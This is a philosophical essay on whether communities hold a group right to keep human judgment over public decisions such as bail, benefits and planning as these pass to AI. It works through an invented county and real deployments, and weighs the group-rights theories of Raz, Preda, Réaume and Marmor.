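# Group rights to keep human judgment over societal decisions

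## The claim that a group may keep human judgment

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, who waits in jail for trial and what a family may build on its land. Much of the debate about this practice concerns whether the individual affected can get an explanation, an appeal or a human decision-maker. A less familiar proposal is that a people, a profession or a local community can have a group right to keep human judgment over its common decisions, and that whoever moves those decisions wholesale to AI wrongs the group. A group right belongs to the group itself rather than to each member separately. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, is a nation's right to govern itself, which does not reduce to each citizen's right to run his or her own life.

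### A county that stops judging

An invented county of 200,000 people illustrates the proposal. It has an elected board and four offices, which together make about 40,000 decisions a year. The benefits office decides who qualifies for help with rent and food. The bail court decides which defendants go home before trial, and on what conditions. The planning office rules on proposals for extensions, houses and shops, and the school office assigns children to schools when popular ones have too few seats.

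Suppose the benefits office has a backlog, so it buys an AI system that drafts decisions for caseworkers to sign. The drafts are good, the caseworkers change few of them, and after a year the office lets the system issue decisions directly. The bail court then does the same, followed by planning and schools. Each office has its own reasons and its own budget, and the board never debates the four changes together. By the sixth year the systems issue all 40,000 decisions, and officials see a file only when somebody asks for a review, which every resident still has a legal right to do. Each year 800 people ask, a qualified officer looks at each file afresh within ten days, and the officer changes the result in 90 cases.

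The county has then respected the personal right in every case, but no human has judged the other 39,200 cases. The right covers only the holder's own file. If a resident wants her county to decide for itself who is jailed before trial, she can't achieve that by asking for a review of her rent benefit. If all 40,000 people asked for a review, human officers would judge every case again, but she has no right to require the others to ask.

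Reviewers also work one file at a time, while much of what a county decides lies in the pattern across files. Through hundreds of placements, the school office decides how much a sibling already at the school counts relative to a long bus ride. A reviewer who moves one child up the list applies that weighting or makes an exception to it, but does not set it. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, an essay on Schneier on Security, argues that street-level implementation shapes and changes policy as often as it executes it. If so, four offices that hand over implementation also hand over a good part of county policy, even though the board still passes every ordinance.

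Officials may also lose the skill to judge cases themselves. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how an algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. Eventually clerks seldom override it, partly because the institution discourages deviation and partly because they have forgotten how. Sorota offers little measurement to support this diagnosis, and skill presumably fades faster in some offices than in others. The county's argument requires only a mild loss of skill. A review officer who joined after the changeover knows the benefit rules mainly through the system's past decisions, and will tend to check new decisions against old ones.

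A group right, held by the people of the county together, would address this gap. It would oblige the board, the offices, the state government and the vendors not to move most decisions in a domain to AI without the group's own agreement, and not to leave the county unable to take those decisions back. The residents could then complain in the sixth year even if none of them had a personal grievance.

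### Judgment, delegation and alienation

Judgment means weighing the reasons for and against a decision and answering for the result. A bail officer judges when she weighs a defendant's missed court date against his new job and his sick mother, and then has to defend her decision to a judge, a newspaper or the defendant himself. Calculation means applying a procedure to inputs to get a result, with nobody answering for how the procedure weighed the case at hand.

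A person may only be calculating, as when a clerk adds up points from a table. A current AI model can set out the considerations in a bail case and balance them in clear prose, so weighing reasons no longer separates officials from software. The definition of judgment therefore rests mostly on answering for the result. An AI system cannot lose an election or a job, and it cannot owe anybody an apology. *The classical key to the AI revolution*, an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, treats agency and the accountability that goes with it, both individual and collective, as an essential part of democratic decision-making.

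The board answers for buying the system and for its overall results. But no official weighed this defendant's job against his missed court date, so no official can defend that judgment as their own. Better explanations would help the defendant understand the outcome, but there would still be no official who had made that judgment. Sorota argues that a decision "is still a decision imposed" even when it is perfectly explained.

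Delegation means letting another decide while keeping the authority and the practical ability to take the decision back. Alienation means giving up that authority permanently. The county starts with delegation, because the board can cancel any of the four contracts by a vote. Over six years, however, the last officer who ever set bail conditions retires, and the case records come to exist only in the vendor's format. The board keeps its authority but can no longer take the decisions back in practice. The arrangement has therefore stopped being delegation without becoming alienation, and no one could name the date when this happened.

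A transfer is wholesale if it moves most decisions in a domain to AI, whether by one act or by many small ones. It can still be a delegation if the county keeps enough trained people and usable records to reverse it. A county could also alienate a single small decision without making a wholesale transfer.

### Public decisions passing to AI in 2026

Some governments now use AI much as the county's benefits office did in its first year. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) describes PlanAssist, a tool that Google DeepMind developed with the UK government. It handles routine planning checks for local authorities and reduces the time they need to assess householder applications by up to 58%. The government is extending it to 12 more councils, according to GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026). The tool marks an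 application as a recommended approval "for planner review," so a planner still decides.

Australia has gone further in care for older people. Its Integrated Assessment Tool determines a person's needs and eligibility for subsidised care at home. It can also affect how the person and the government share the costs, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Assessors had expected to exercise clinical judgment over the tool's results, but HelloCare (2026), a trade publication, reports that they could no longer do so when the home-care programme launched in November 2025. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that assessors have no legal authority to replace a result even when they think it clinically inappropriate, as EconoTimes reported in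 *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

Individual review has continued in the meantime. Aged Care Guide lists 132 reviews that varied or set aside a decision, 92 that affirmed one, 215 that applicants withdrew and 102 without legal standing. Some people therefore get a different decision, but the algorithm still produces the first one for everyone. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an opposition bill would let assessors override the algorithm again.

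The Australian tool is a rules-based algorithm that sorts people into funding levels, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO). Officials can therefore lose their authority to judge even when the software is fairly simple, and here they lost it through a choice about law and design. Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, reports that algorithms assess need in disability support as well as aged care.

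In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates government announced a plan to move, within two years, 50% of government sectors, services and operations to autonomous "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own initiative (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). In May, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* specified "autonomous execution and decision-making." The first four agents include one for procurement, according to Dubai Protocol. The 50% target doesn't specify how many decisions officials will keep. But a government that met it would come close to wholesale transfer through one announced plan, whereas the invented county drifted into it.

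### What kind of right it would be

The usual way to describe the form of a right comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the standard definitions. Three of his forms matter here. A person has a claim when someone owes her a duty. For example, a resident has a claim to her review within ten days because the benefits office has a duty to her to provide it. A power is the ability to change one's own or another's legal or moral relations. The board has the power to cancel the bail contract, and cancelling it would put human officers back under a duty to decide. A person has an immunity when others lack the power to change her position. If state law gives the board no power to sign bail decisions away permanently, residents have an immunity against that.

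A waiver is a right-holder's choice not to insist on a right in a given case. A resident who ticks a box declining review waives her claim for that decision only. She still holds the right and can insist on review of the next decision.

The county's group right would combine all three forms. The offices' duty not to transfer decisions wholesale corresponds to a claim, and the ability to take decisions back is a power. The group would also need an immunity, because otherwise the board could vote the claim away just before signing a contract.

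Form alone does not make something a right. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that if your city council has no power to award you a pension, you are immune from its awarding you one, but it would be odd to call that immunity a right. Philosophers therefore also ask what a right does for its holder, and two theories dominate their answers.

According to the choice theory, to have a right is to control whether others must perform a duty. The resident has a right to her review because she can insist on it or release the office from providing it. A group can have such control only if it has some way of making decisions, which the county does through its elected board. But the board approved or at least tolerated all four changes, so if it acts for the group, the group has exercised its right and nobody has infringed it. A choice theorist who disagrees has to show that the group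 decides in some other way, perhaps by referendum. Choice theorists also cannot recognise a right that its holder has no power to waive, which matters if the aim is to protect the county from its own decisions.

According to the interest theory, someone has a right when their interest is enough to put others under a duty. Joseph Raz gave the best-known version. A six-year-old cannot insist on a fair school placement or waive it, but an interest theorist can say that she has a right to one because her education matters enough to put the school office under a duty. Not every interest creates a right. For example, a landlord may care a great deal about whether a tenant's rent benefit arrives, but has no right to have it paid.

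One resident's interest in living in a county that judges for itself is real but slight, and hardly enough to require four offices to rehire their staff. Raz faced a similar problem with journalists, whose right to protect their sources he based on the public's interest in an independent press. Frances Kamm objected that the journalist's own interest is then not sufficient to justify the right, though Raz's definition requires it to be. If the interests of 200,000 people have to justify the county's right, the right may belong to all of them together, and Raz set conditions for collective rights of that kind.

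The group right also protects a different kind of good from the personal right. A public good, such as street lighting, is one that nobody in the group can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce. A human review is a private good, because the office can refuse it and an hour an officer spends on one file can't be spent on another. The county's working ability to judge is much closer to a public good. A practised bail team that could take the work back next month protects every resident, including those who never go to court, and protecting one resident does not reduce the protection of others.

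People tend to underpay for such goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a two-person example that can be applied to the bail team. Suppose keeping the team in practice costs 150 and two residents each value it at 100. If both pay, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, she loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both end at zero. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the team disbands even though both would have preferred to share the cost.

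None of this gives anyone a right to the bail team. A town that switches off its street lamps to save money may be unwise without wronging anyone. The economics can explain how a county loses something its residents value, but an argument for a group right must also explain why the residents may demand it.

### Three positions that resemble the group right

The most similar claim is for a personal right to a human decision. *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany, 2023) assesses whether this right merits international recognition by comparing the arguments for it with those that supported earlier human rights. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued against such a right. Resolving this dispute would not settle the county's situation, because the county honoured the personal right throughout. A right also does not become a group right just because only the group's members have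 it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a university member's right to use the library is an individual right, and so is a resident's right to review.

A policy preference for human officials is weaker than a right to keep human judgment, but also more demanding. It is weaker because a majority may trade it for lower taxes at the next budget, whereas a right gives others a duty that does not lapse just because some social aim would go better without it. It is more demanding because someone with this preference wants people to do the work, whereas a group with the right could discuss the matter properly and then let AI handle every planning application in the county.

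The last position is a prediction that AI will decide badly. Sorota cites one serious case, the Dutch use of automated systems in welfare, which led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. But an objection based on error no longer holds once the systems improve, and it applies equally to careless officials. The Australian Ombudsman's findings show that it is possible to object to who decides without claiming that the decisions are wrong. As EconoTimes notes, the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, but the Ombudsman still found the system's administration unreasonable and recommended giving human decision-makers the authority to substitute their own decision. That remedy works case by case and would not amount to a group right, though it also concerns who has the authority to decide.

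Anyone who defends the group right should therefore assume that the systems are good. Suppose the county's bail system jails 40 fewer people a year who would have turned up for trial anyway than humans would. Returning bail decisions to humans would then jail 40 more such people each year, and a defender of the right has to be able to justify that to them.

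## Group rights and who could hold this one

The county's right could belong to its residents jointly, or to the county as a body that outlasts any of them. The political philosopher Peter Jones drew this distinction in 1999. Under the collective conception, a group's members hold the right jointly, and it rests on their moral standing alone. Under the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single entity with its own standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a collective right as "their" right and a corporate right as "its" right.

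The difference affects who was wronged. By the sixth year, some residents who lived there when the benefits office bought its system have died or moved away, and others have moved in. A corporate right has had the same holder throughout, but the holders of a collective right have, strictly speaking, changed with every arrival and departure. This may matter little in practice as long as the residents' interests stay much the same.

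It also affects who can owe the duty. Preda (2013) explains in *Group rights and shared interests* that a group cannot hold a collective right against its own members, because each member would then hold a right partly against herself. So the county's residents could not jointly hold a right against neighbours who would rather have AI decide. They can jointly hold one against the board, the state government and the vendor, because these are organisations rather than residents, even though the officials who handed bail decisions to AI may well live in the county.

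### Raz's conditions and the problem of numbers

Joseph Raz gave the most influential statement of the collective conception in 1986. One of his three conditions is that a collective right must exist because some aspect of human interests justifies putting others under a duty. The county's prestige, or the survival of its bail court, therefore counts only if it matters to somebody's life.

The right must also be a right to a public good, and the group must have it because that good serves people's interests as members. A resident's interest in the county's ability to judge who goes to jail before trial qualifies, because she has it as a resident and shares it with the others, but her interest in her own rent benefit does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may not need to form a group already to have such a right. For example, pedestrians in a city with dangerous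 traffic might together have a right to safe walkways, even though they share only an interest in walking safely.

Finally, a single member's interest in the good must not be enough by itself to justify the duty. If one resident's interest were enough, she would have an individual right and would not need the group.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work together. Suppose that keeping a practised team of human bail officers places a burden of 1,000 units on those who must provide it, counting money, effort and whatever else they give up. Each resident's interest in having the team is worth 0.5 units. In a town of 5,000 people, these interests add up to 2,500 units, enough to justify the duty, but in a town of 1,500 they add up to only 750, which is too little. The threshold is 2,000 residents. No single resident has the right alone in either town, because her interest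 is still worth only 0.5 units.

A resident of the smaller town may find it strange that she has no share in any right to human judgment, though she cares about it exactly as much as a resident of the larger town. Philosophers such as Yael Tamir reject rights that depend on adding up interests in this way. People value rights partly because they protect a person from losing out whenever many others would gain a little, and here many small gains produce the right itself. Suppose the 40 extra people whom the county's human officers would needlessly jail in a year lose 500 units each, or 20,000 in all. The interests of the 200,000 residents, at 0.5 each, come to 100,000. If the county decided by simple addition, it would jail the 40 people to satisfy a mild interest that many others share.

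Part of this objection has a good answer. When a linguistic minority asks for public services in its own language, its size seems relevant because providing the services places a burden on other people. Residents of the small town count for as much as anyone else, but together they are asking others to bear a burden of 1,000 for a benefit of 750.

That answer doesn't help the 40 people in jail. To protect them, a defender of the county's right has to accept that individual rights limit group rights, as most people already accept for a nation's right to govern itself. The residents' combined interests could then outweigh a budget saving or a vendor's lost contract, but not a defendant's right to liberty. If defendants have a right to the more accurate system, the residents' interests couldn't override it, however many residents there were.

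### Groups that can act

Raz's conditions do not require a group to be able to act. But defenders of the corporate conception need a reason to treat the group itself as a right-holder, and several find one in its capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main accounts, including Peter French's from 1984. French distinguished mere collections of people, such as those waiting at a bus stop, from organisations such as the Red Cross or a business corporation. An organisation has offices, rules and a way of making decisions, and it stays the same organisation when people join or leave. French argued that it can also have purposes, decide rationally about them and change its conduct in response to ethical criticism, and he concluded that such organisations are moral persons with rights.

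Christian List and Philip Pettit set a similar test in 2011, under which a group is an agent if it can form beliefs and desires, act on them and keep them reasonably consistent. In their account, the group's attitudes depend on those of its members but can't be reduced to them. Suppose a panel of three bail judges must release a defendant if he is likely to return to court and is not dangerous. One judge believes both things, another believes he is likely to return but is dangerous, and the third believes he is harmless but unlikely to return. Two of the three accept each point, so if the panel votes on each point and follows the results, it releases him, even though two of its members would have detained him.

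List and Pettit do not think agency is enough for rights, since a robot could be an agent without having any. A group must also be able to take on obligations, honour them and hold others to theirs. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) describes the organisation this requires. Members must follow the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, and the group must be able to adapt its actions to its goals and keep its commitments.

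Preda, a choice theorist, argued in 2012 that only groups with a collective decision procedure can act intentionally as groups, and so only they can have rights. On this view, an ethnic group without such a procedure has no rights of its own, though its members do. Litalien (2020), in *Group Agency, Interference and Domination*, takes a broader view and counts some "goal-oriented collectives" as agents alongside formal organisations. Litalien argues that Indigenous peoples in Canada can be agents, and that outsiders who interfere with or dominate a people also damage the agency of its members. Litalien concludes that such peoples need collective legal rights to self-determination, and the argument does not depend on the value of their culture.

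### Groups that have interests

A group that cannot act may still have interests. Newman (2012), in *Value Collectivism, Collective Rights, and Self-Threatening Theory*, gives the example of a linguistic minority that controls its own schools. Running the schools creates work for many members and directly satisfies few of their individual interests, but it helps the community flourish over the long term, which improves the members' lives. Newman calls this an irreducibly collective interest because the members have it only through their part in the community. He still holds that groups must ultimately serve their members.

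Newman applies this account to any group with central values and a structure that defines its membership, from churches and corporations to hockey teams. Miodrag Jovanović, the legal theorist whose book Newman was reviewing, goes further by defending value-collectivism, the view that a group can have value independently of what it contributes to its members' well-being. But he gives collective rights only to groups that exist before the law recognises them, such as nations and religious communities. In his view, trade unions and corporations must rely on their members' individual rights.

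This restriction matters for professions, whose boundaries the law often draws. Newman objects that it gives too much weight to legal form. Workers whom a statute bars from forming a union may already share an identity and commitments, and it would be odd if they lost their standing as a group when the law recognised them. Law can also create a group that later becomes as real as any other. A union's right to strike is also hard to explain as a set of individual rights, since a strike may harm some of the workers.

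### A people, a profession, a town and humanity

The accounts give different answers about who could hold a right to keep human judgment.

| Group | Collective conception (Raz) | Agency accounts | Newman | Jovanović |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A people | Yes, if enough members share the interest | Yes, if it is organised | Yes | Yes |
| A profession | Perhaps, with help from the public's interest | Its professional body only | Yes | No, if the law created it |
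| A town | Yes, if it is large enough for the cost | Yes, as a municipality | Yes, if residents share central values | No |
| Humanity | Perhaps, against organisations only | No | Doubtful | No |

A people has the best claim to this right. It usually has enough members to satisfy Raz, and it has the shared life and long history that Newman and Jovanović look for. The main obstacle is agency. Many regard the Kurds as a single enduring nation although they have no state, but French or Preda would ask how the Kurds make decisions as a group. An organised part of a people could qualify even if the people as a whole did not.

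A profession may be too small to meet Raz's conditions. If 900 planners each have an interest worth 0.5 units, their interests total 450, well short of 1,000. Raz also counts the interests of outsiders, as in the case of journalists who protect their sources. The public's interest in having experienced planners could make up the difference, but most of the justification would then come from the interests of people outside the profession. Agency accounts would give the right to a professional body with a council and rules, rather than to everyone who does planning work.

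Towns and counties easily pass the agency tests because they have elected boards. In the invented county, though, the board let the four changes happen. Newman's account avoids this difficulty because a group can have an interest that its leaders neglect. His account would apply more readily to a town with a strong common life than to a county whose residents share little besides four offices and taxes. Jovanović would exclude both, since a municipality is a legal creation and living in one does not make people a national, ethnic, linguistic or religious group.

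Humanity has no spokesperson and no way to make or keep a commitment. According to Hartney (1991), in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights*, Virginia Held has argued that people have obligations to humanity collectively and that humanity has a corresponding right. This right is hard to fit into the corporate conception. Waldron (2002), in *Taking Group Rights Carefully*, suggests treating a community as an individual in its relations with other groups or with the wider society, but there are no other groups or wider society outside humanity. On the collective conception, every human being is a member of the group, so no human being can owe the duty as an outsider. States and companies could still owe it as organisations. This is humanity's best claim to the right, and it depends on organisations being able to bear duties that do not simply pass to the people in them.

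### Objections to the very idea

Seymour (2025) observes in *Individual and Collective Rights* that many English-language philosophers reject collective rights because they do not believe collective entities exist. Jan Narveson wrote that only individuals can literally reason and deliberate. This claim is a problem for a group right to keep human judgment, because a county that cannot deliberate has no judgment of its own to keep. James Graff similarly argued that courts may find it useful to treat a corporation as a person, but "fictitious entities have no rights."

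Both objections apply to the corporate conception. On the collective conception, residents and officials do the judging, and "the county" is a name for them acting together. In *Collective Rights?*, Narveson (1991) accepts that individualism leaves room for group rights in some reasonable sense of the term. Waldron offers a partial defence of the corporate conception. He argues that a decision by majority rule is not simply the decisions of the majority's members, because a rule turns their votes into a decision of the group. The panel of three bail judges illustrates this, since it can release a man whom two of its members would jail. But Waldron claims only that group rights are logically possible. Anyone who asserts one must still identify a real community and show that its interests are important enough to bind others.

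Michael Hartney defends value-individualism, the view that only the lives of individuals have ultimate value, and argues that it rules out moral rights for groups. If value-individualism is true, Jovanović's account fails, but the collective conception is unaffected because it doesn't depend on groups having value of their own. Some corporate accounts are also compatible with value-individualism. List and Pettit agree that only what is good for individuals is good, but infer that groups should have fewer rights than people, and only rights that benefit people. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, similarly holds that individuals are ends in themselves in a way that groups are not, but that groups still have rights.

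In his notes, Hartney also distinguishes value-individualism from the view that collective goods are valuable only as means to something else. A person can therefore believe that only individual lives ultimately matter and still think that taking part in a self-governing county is part of what makes a life good.

James Griffin's criticism applies to both conceptions. He examines alleged group rights one at a time and argues that each either reduces to individual rights or is not a right. In the county, the individual rights would include the right to vote for the board and the right to a human review. The county respected both and still stopped judging, but Griffin could reply that this loss, like the loss of the street lamps, wrongs nobody. To answer him, a defender has to show that the residents' shared interest is weighty enough to bind the board, not just that individual rights don't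 fully protect it.

The last objection is that the law may create the group it claims to give a right to, because most groups belong to larger groups, contain smaller ones and change over time. A man who lives across the county line can be arrested in the county and appear before its bail court, but he is not one of its 200,000 residents. This is a problem for any corporate account that assumes the group exists before the law recognises it. Under the collective conception, the group can include everyone who shares the interest, even commuters and neighbours if necessary.

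Boundaries cause a different problem when a right depends on numbers. Two neighbouring towns of 1,500 people have 750 units each, short of the 1,000 each needs for a right. If they merge, they have 1,500 units and acquire the right, although nobody's interest has changed. This is less arbitrary than it looks if one bail team can serve both towns, because the merger then halves the burden per resident. If the merged town needs two teams, the burden is 2,000 units and the town still has no right.

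### Preda's dilemma

Preda criticizes the collective conception of group rights, though she does not deny that groups can have rights. She objects in particular to the idea that individuals' shared interests can give a group a right. By Raz's own conditions, each member's interest is too weak to justify the duty, so the fact that people share it must add something to the justification.

Preda finds it implausible that sharing an interest makes the interest itself more valuable. An orchestra produces something new because its instruments play different parts that fit together, but people with the same interest are more like an orchestra playing a single note, which only gets louder. If a new and weightier interest did emerge, it would be additional to the members' interests and held by the group as a separate entity, which is the corporate conception.

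The other possibility is that each interest keeps its value of 0.5 and there are more of them. Preda thinks this can justify a duty. For example, it is at least plausible that one should save many people from paralysis rather than one person from death. But modern interest theorists hold that rights come before duties and explain them. They adopted this view in response to H. L. A. Hart's objection that if a right-holder is merely whoever benefits from a duty, talk of rights adds nothing to talk of duties. In the town of 5,000, this order seems to be reversed, because one first calculates that the duty's benefits outweigh its burdens and then assigns a right to match it.

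Even if there is a right, Preda argues, the interests that justify it do not settle who holds it. The journalist's right, for instance, is hers and not the public's. Many people's interests may be needed to justify a duty to keep the air clean, but each person breathes separately and can have a separate right. If cyclists held a right to a cycle path jointly, in the way that several people jointly lift heavy furniture, each cyclist would be necessary to the right, and it would, oddly, disappear when one of them left the city. Preda prefers to say that each cyclist has a more basic right, perhaps to a share of public resources, and that a cycle path is a way to honour many such rights at once. The basic right would then come before the duty, as interest theorists want.

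Goods that consist in a shared activity do not change her conclusion, although Denise Réaume has argued that only groups can have rights to them. A right to people's participation would be a right against the group's own members, so only a corporate group could hold it. Outsiders owe non-interference or resources, and individuals can have rights to those.

The defender of the county's right therefore faces a dilemma. If the right rests on the interests of 200,000 residents, it becomes 200,000 individual rights. Basing it on an interest of the county that can't be reduced to theirs gives the county its own standing, with interests that may conflict with those of its residents and sometimes override them. Preda notes that Raz himself, writing with Avishai Margalit, described group interests as related to members' interests only in "non-reductive and generally indirect" ways. She thinks the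 choice theory offers a less troublesome basis for group rights, but in the county the right would then be exercised by the board that approved the changes.

### Why the residents might hold the right together

The best reply draws on an argument by Jones. If only one citizen had a right that his nation govern itself, the others would have to live in a self-governing nation because he was entitled to it. He would then have a right over their lives that they did not have themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to explain why rights to goods such as self-government normally belong to groups. The explanation relies on the equal standing of the people involved and does not assume that a group has interests of its own.

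Giving every citizen the same right separately would remove the inequality but leave a similar problem. The decision whether to keep human officers in the bail court applies to everybody. If each of the 200,000 residents had her own right to have the court keep them, any one resident could insist on it even after the other 199,999 had agreed to a change. Equal residents can share control over such a decision only if they hold the right together.

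Preda could answer that no resident has a right to the whole bail team, only to a share of resources. In the town of 5,000, each resident's share of the 1,000 units is 0.2. The town could disband the team and still honour every individual right by giving each resident something else worth 0.2 units, such as a lower tax bill. That may be fair to cyclists who do not get their path, but it does not address a complaint about who decides. A resident's share of the authority to decide is something like a vote, which has an effect only in combination with other votes.

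The furniture example also falls short of proving Preda's point. Six people can jointly carry a piano that four could manage, even though none of the six is necessary. Similarly, almost 3,000 people could leave the town of 5,000 before the remaining interests no longer outweighed the burden of the duty. The right survives ordinary departures, and newcomers come to hold it too once they share the interest. Preda acknowledges that her criticism about the order of rights and duties applies to the interest theory more generally. Whether a child has a right to schooling also depends on whether her interest justifies the burden on others, yet few people would conclude that she has no such right.

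In a footnote, Preda leaves open the possibility that people who all take part in a joint activity jointly hold a right against outsiders, depending on what counts as a joint activity. Most residents never decide a bail case or a planning application, so a defender who relies on this possibility would have to count voting, attending meetings and holding officials to account as taking part in the county's judgment.

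The reply works for control over who decides, which residents can have only together. It doesn't work for faster or more accurate decisions, which benefit them individually. It shows only that if the residents have a right to keep human judgment, they hold it jointly. The value of 0.5 was an assumption. If living in a county that judges for itself is worth only 0.001 units to each resident, the total for all 200,000 is 200 units, and the board doesn't owe them a bail team.

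## Shared judgment as a participatory good

Whether the residents have a right to keep human judgment depends partly on what they lose without it. They lose a bail team that could take over if the software failed, which is a good much like street lighting. They may also lose the activity of judging together. The Canadian legal scholar Denise Réaume calls this kind of good participatory, meaning that it consists in a shared activity that one person can enjoy only if others take part. Better software could match or improve on the bail team's results, but it couldn't supply an activity whose value lies in doing it with other people.

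### Clean air, friendship and language

Réaume contrasts participatory goods with clean air. Each resident breathes separately, so clean air is good for her whether or not it is good for her neighbour. Friendship is a participatory good because neither friend can enjoy it unless the other does. The same is true of two other examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a team game and a lively party. It is partly true of a language, whose last speaker can still read its poems but has nobody to talk to in it.

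Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, distinguishes public goods from collective goods, which people must act together to produce, and common goods, which people can enjoy only in the company of others. A street lamp is public even if a single shopkeeper paid for it, but it isn't common, because it works just as well for someone walking alone.

Marmor's common goods are roughly Réaume's participatory goods. Jeremy Waldron calls them communal goods in *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987), a response to campaigners who had begun to claim peace, a healthy environment and economic development as human rights. Other philosophers have used Charles Taylor's idea of irreducibly social goods to argue that any right to such a good must belong to a group.

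Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, adds that the activity must be valuable even if it produces nothing else of value. Six people carrying a piano upstairs act together but would happily use a crane, whereas six people playing music together wouldn't accept a recording as a substitute. A defender of the county's right has to show that judging is more like playing music, in that it is valuable apart from the decisions it produces.

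### Whether an individual can hold the right

Réaume argues that only groups can have rights to participatory goods. A violinist can have a right that nobody stop her from playing in an orchestra, but the right that the orchestra play as an orchestra belongs to the players together, because none of them can enjoy that good alone. Waldron reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that an individual has a right only if her interest considered on its own can justify a duty, and that communal goods are valuable to the members of a group considered together.

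Marmor replies that Waldron confuses the thing that has a property with the people who benefit from that property. The party's conviviality benefits the guests, not the party. A guest's interest in it may therefore be important in its own right, even though she can't satisfy it alone. This doesn't weaken the county defender's argument, because the collective conception requires only that the residents benefit.

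Morauta's criticism is more serious. He argues that nothing in the nature of participatory goods prevents an individual from having an "actualization right", a right that the activity take place and therefore that others take part. Other people's interests can also support her right, so she might have it even if her own interest could never justify making others join in. For example, a parent caring for a severely disabled child may have a right to financial support partly because it helps the child, and the parent's interest alone might not have been enough.

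Réaume also argues that these goods require willing participation, which nobody can have a duty to give. That may be true of friendship, but Morauta gives the counterexample of a jazz trio whose exhausted trumpeter plays one evening only because of his obligations to the other two and to the record label. The trio still improvises, and the session is a success. Morauta also notes that if Réaume's argument did work, it would prevent groups, as well as individuals, from having rights to these goods, since somebody would still need a duty to take part willingly.

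Morauta thinks "conditional rights", which are rights to take part if enough others choose to, are more common. The right to marry is a right to marry someone who agrees, and nobody has a duty to agree. A county resident could similarly have a right to take part in public hearings on bail if enough of her neighbours want to hold them. If the board ignored such hearings because software already made the decisions, Morauta could say that the board wronged each of those residents separately.

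This would explain much of the county's complaint without a group right, but not who may decide whether the hearings continue. As with the bail officers, no resident should control that decision alone, so the residents have to hold the right together as equals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Réaume's conclusion therefore depends on a moral assumption about equal standing as well as on the structure of participatory goods.

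Goemans (2018), in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, distinguishes actions that are necessary to produce a participatory good from those that are surplus. If a hearing needs 50 people and 80 come, 30 of the contributions are surplus. Goemans thinks Réaume is right about the necessary contributions, for which one person's interest is too slight to ground a right, and Morauta is right about the surplus. Goemans concludes that both groups and individuals should hold rights to such goods.

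Réaume's own work on Canadian language law narrows the disagreement further. The Canadian constitution lets parents from an official-language minority have their children educated in that language where numbers are sufficient. In *Defining Language Groups*, Réaume (2010) argues that this right exists for the language community's sake, but that an individual member may enforce it once the community is large enough. So one resident could complain on the county's behalf even though the right is not hers alone.

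### Marmor's doubts

Marmor's objection to a right to a common good is moral, not logical. People can enjoy a culture or a sense of solidarity only because others value it too, so a right to such a good would put others under a duty to value it. A government may require people to pay for a theatre, but requiring them to care about drama interferes with their freedom to choose their own values. Marmor thinks such duties are nearly always wrong, but unlike Réaume, he thinks they are possible, since parents may have a duty to love their children.

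Once a common good exists, however, people can have a right to a fair share of it and a right not to be excluded. Marmor applies this to political power. Nobody has a right to have political power exist, but where it does, each citizen may have a right to an equal share. This gives the county's residents surprisingly little protection, because if the county has stopped judging, their shares are still equal even though none of them has any part in a shared judgment.

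Groups can also have rights to the conditions that allow a common good to continue. According to Marmor, Indigenous minorities who claim cultural rights are asking the state for material resources, and nobody outside the minority has to share its values. For the county, these conditions would include trained officers, usable records and hearings whose outcome still matters. The board could provide all of these without requiring anyone to value judging together.

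A right to a shared practice requires people who still want to take part in it. Marmor's example is Yiddish culture, which he considers practically extinct. Since in his view no distinct minority still practises it, a right to it would have to be a right to the culture itself, and nobody has such a right. If the county's residents lost all interest in judging together, they would have no right to have someone revive the practice.

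### The case for judgment

A defender could put the argument for the county's right in four premises:

1. Deliberating about common decisions and answering for them is partly good in itself for the members of a community.
2. The good consists in doing these things together.
3. Decisions by AI end the good, even when their results are better.
4. The members' interest in the good is weighty enough to put others under a duty.

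None of these premises is about the quality of the decisions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly distinguishes the objection that rule by experts increases inequality, which depends on its consequences, from the objection that it amounts to domination, which applies whatever the consequences. The argument from participatory goods is of the second kind, so its defenders have to explain what is missing when the results are excellent.

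Canadian courts have faced a comparable question about language. Some lower courts treated an accused person's right to choose a trial in English or French as part of the right to a fair trial, which requires only that the accused understand the proceedings. On that reading, a bilingual defendant would have no grounds to object to a trial in either language. The Supreme Court rejected it in *R. v. Beaulac* (1999). In *The Demise of the Political Compromise Doctrine*, Réaume welcomes the decision because a language is more than a means of communication. But she finds that the court did not fully explain why using a particular language matters to a community. The county's defender must likewise explain why shared human judgment matters to a community.

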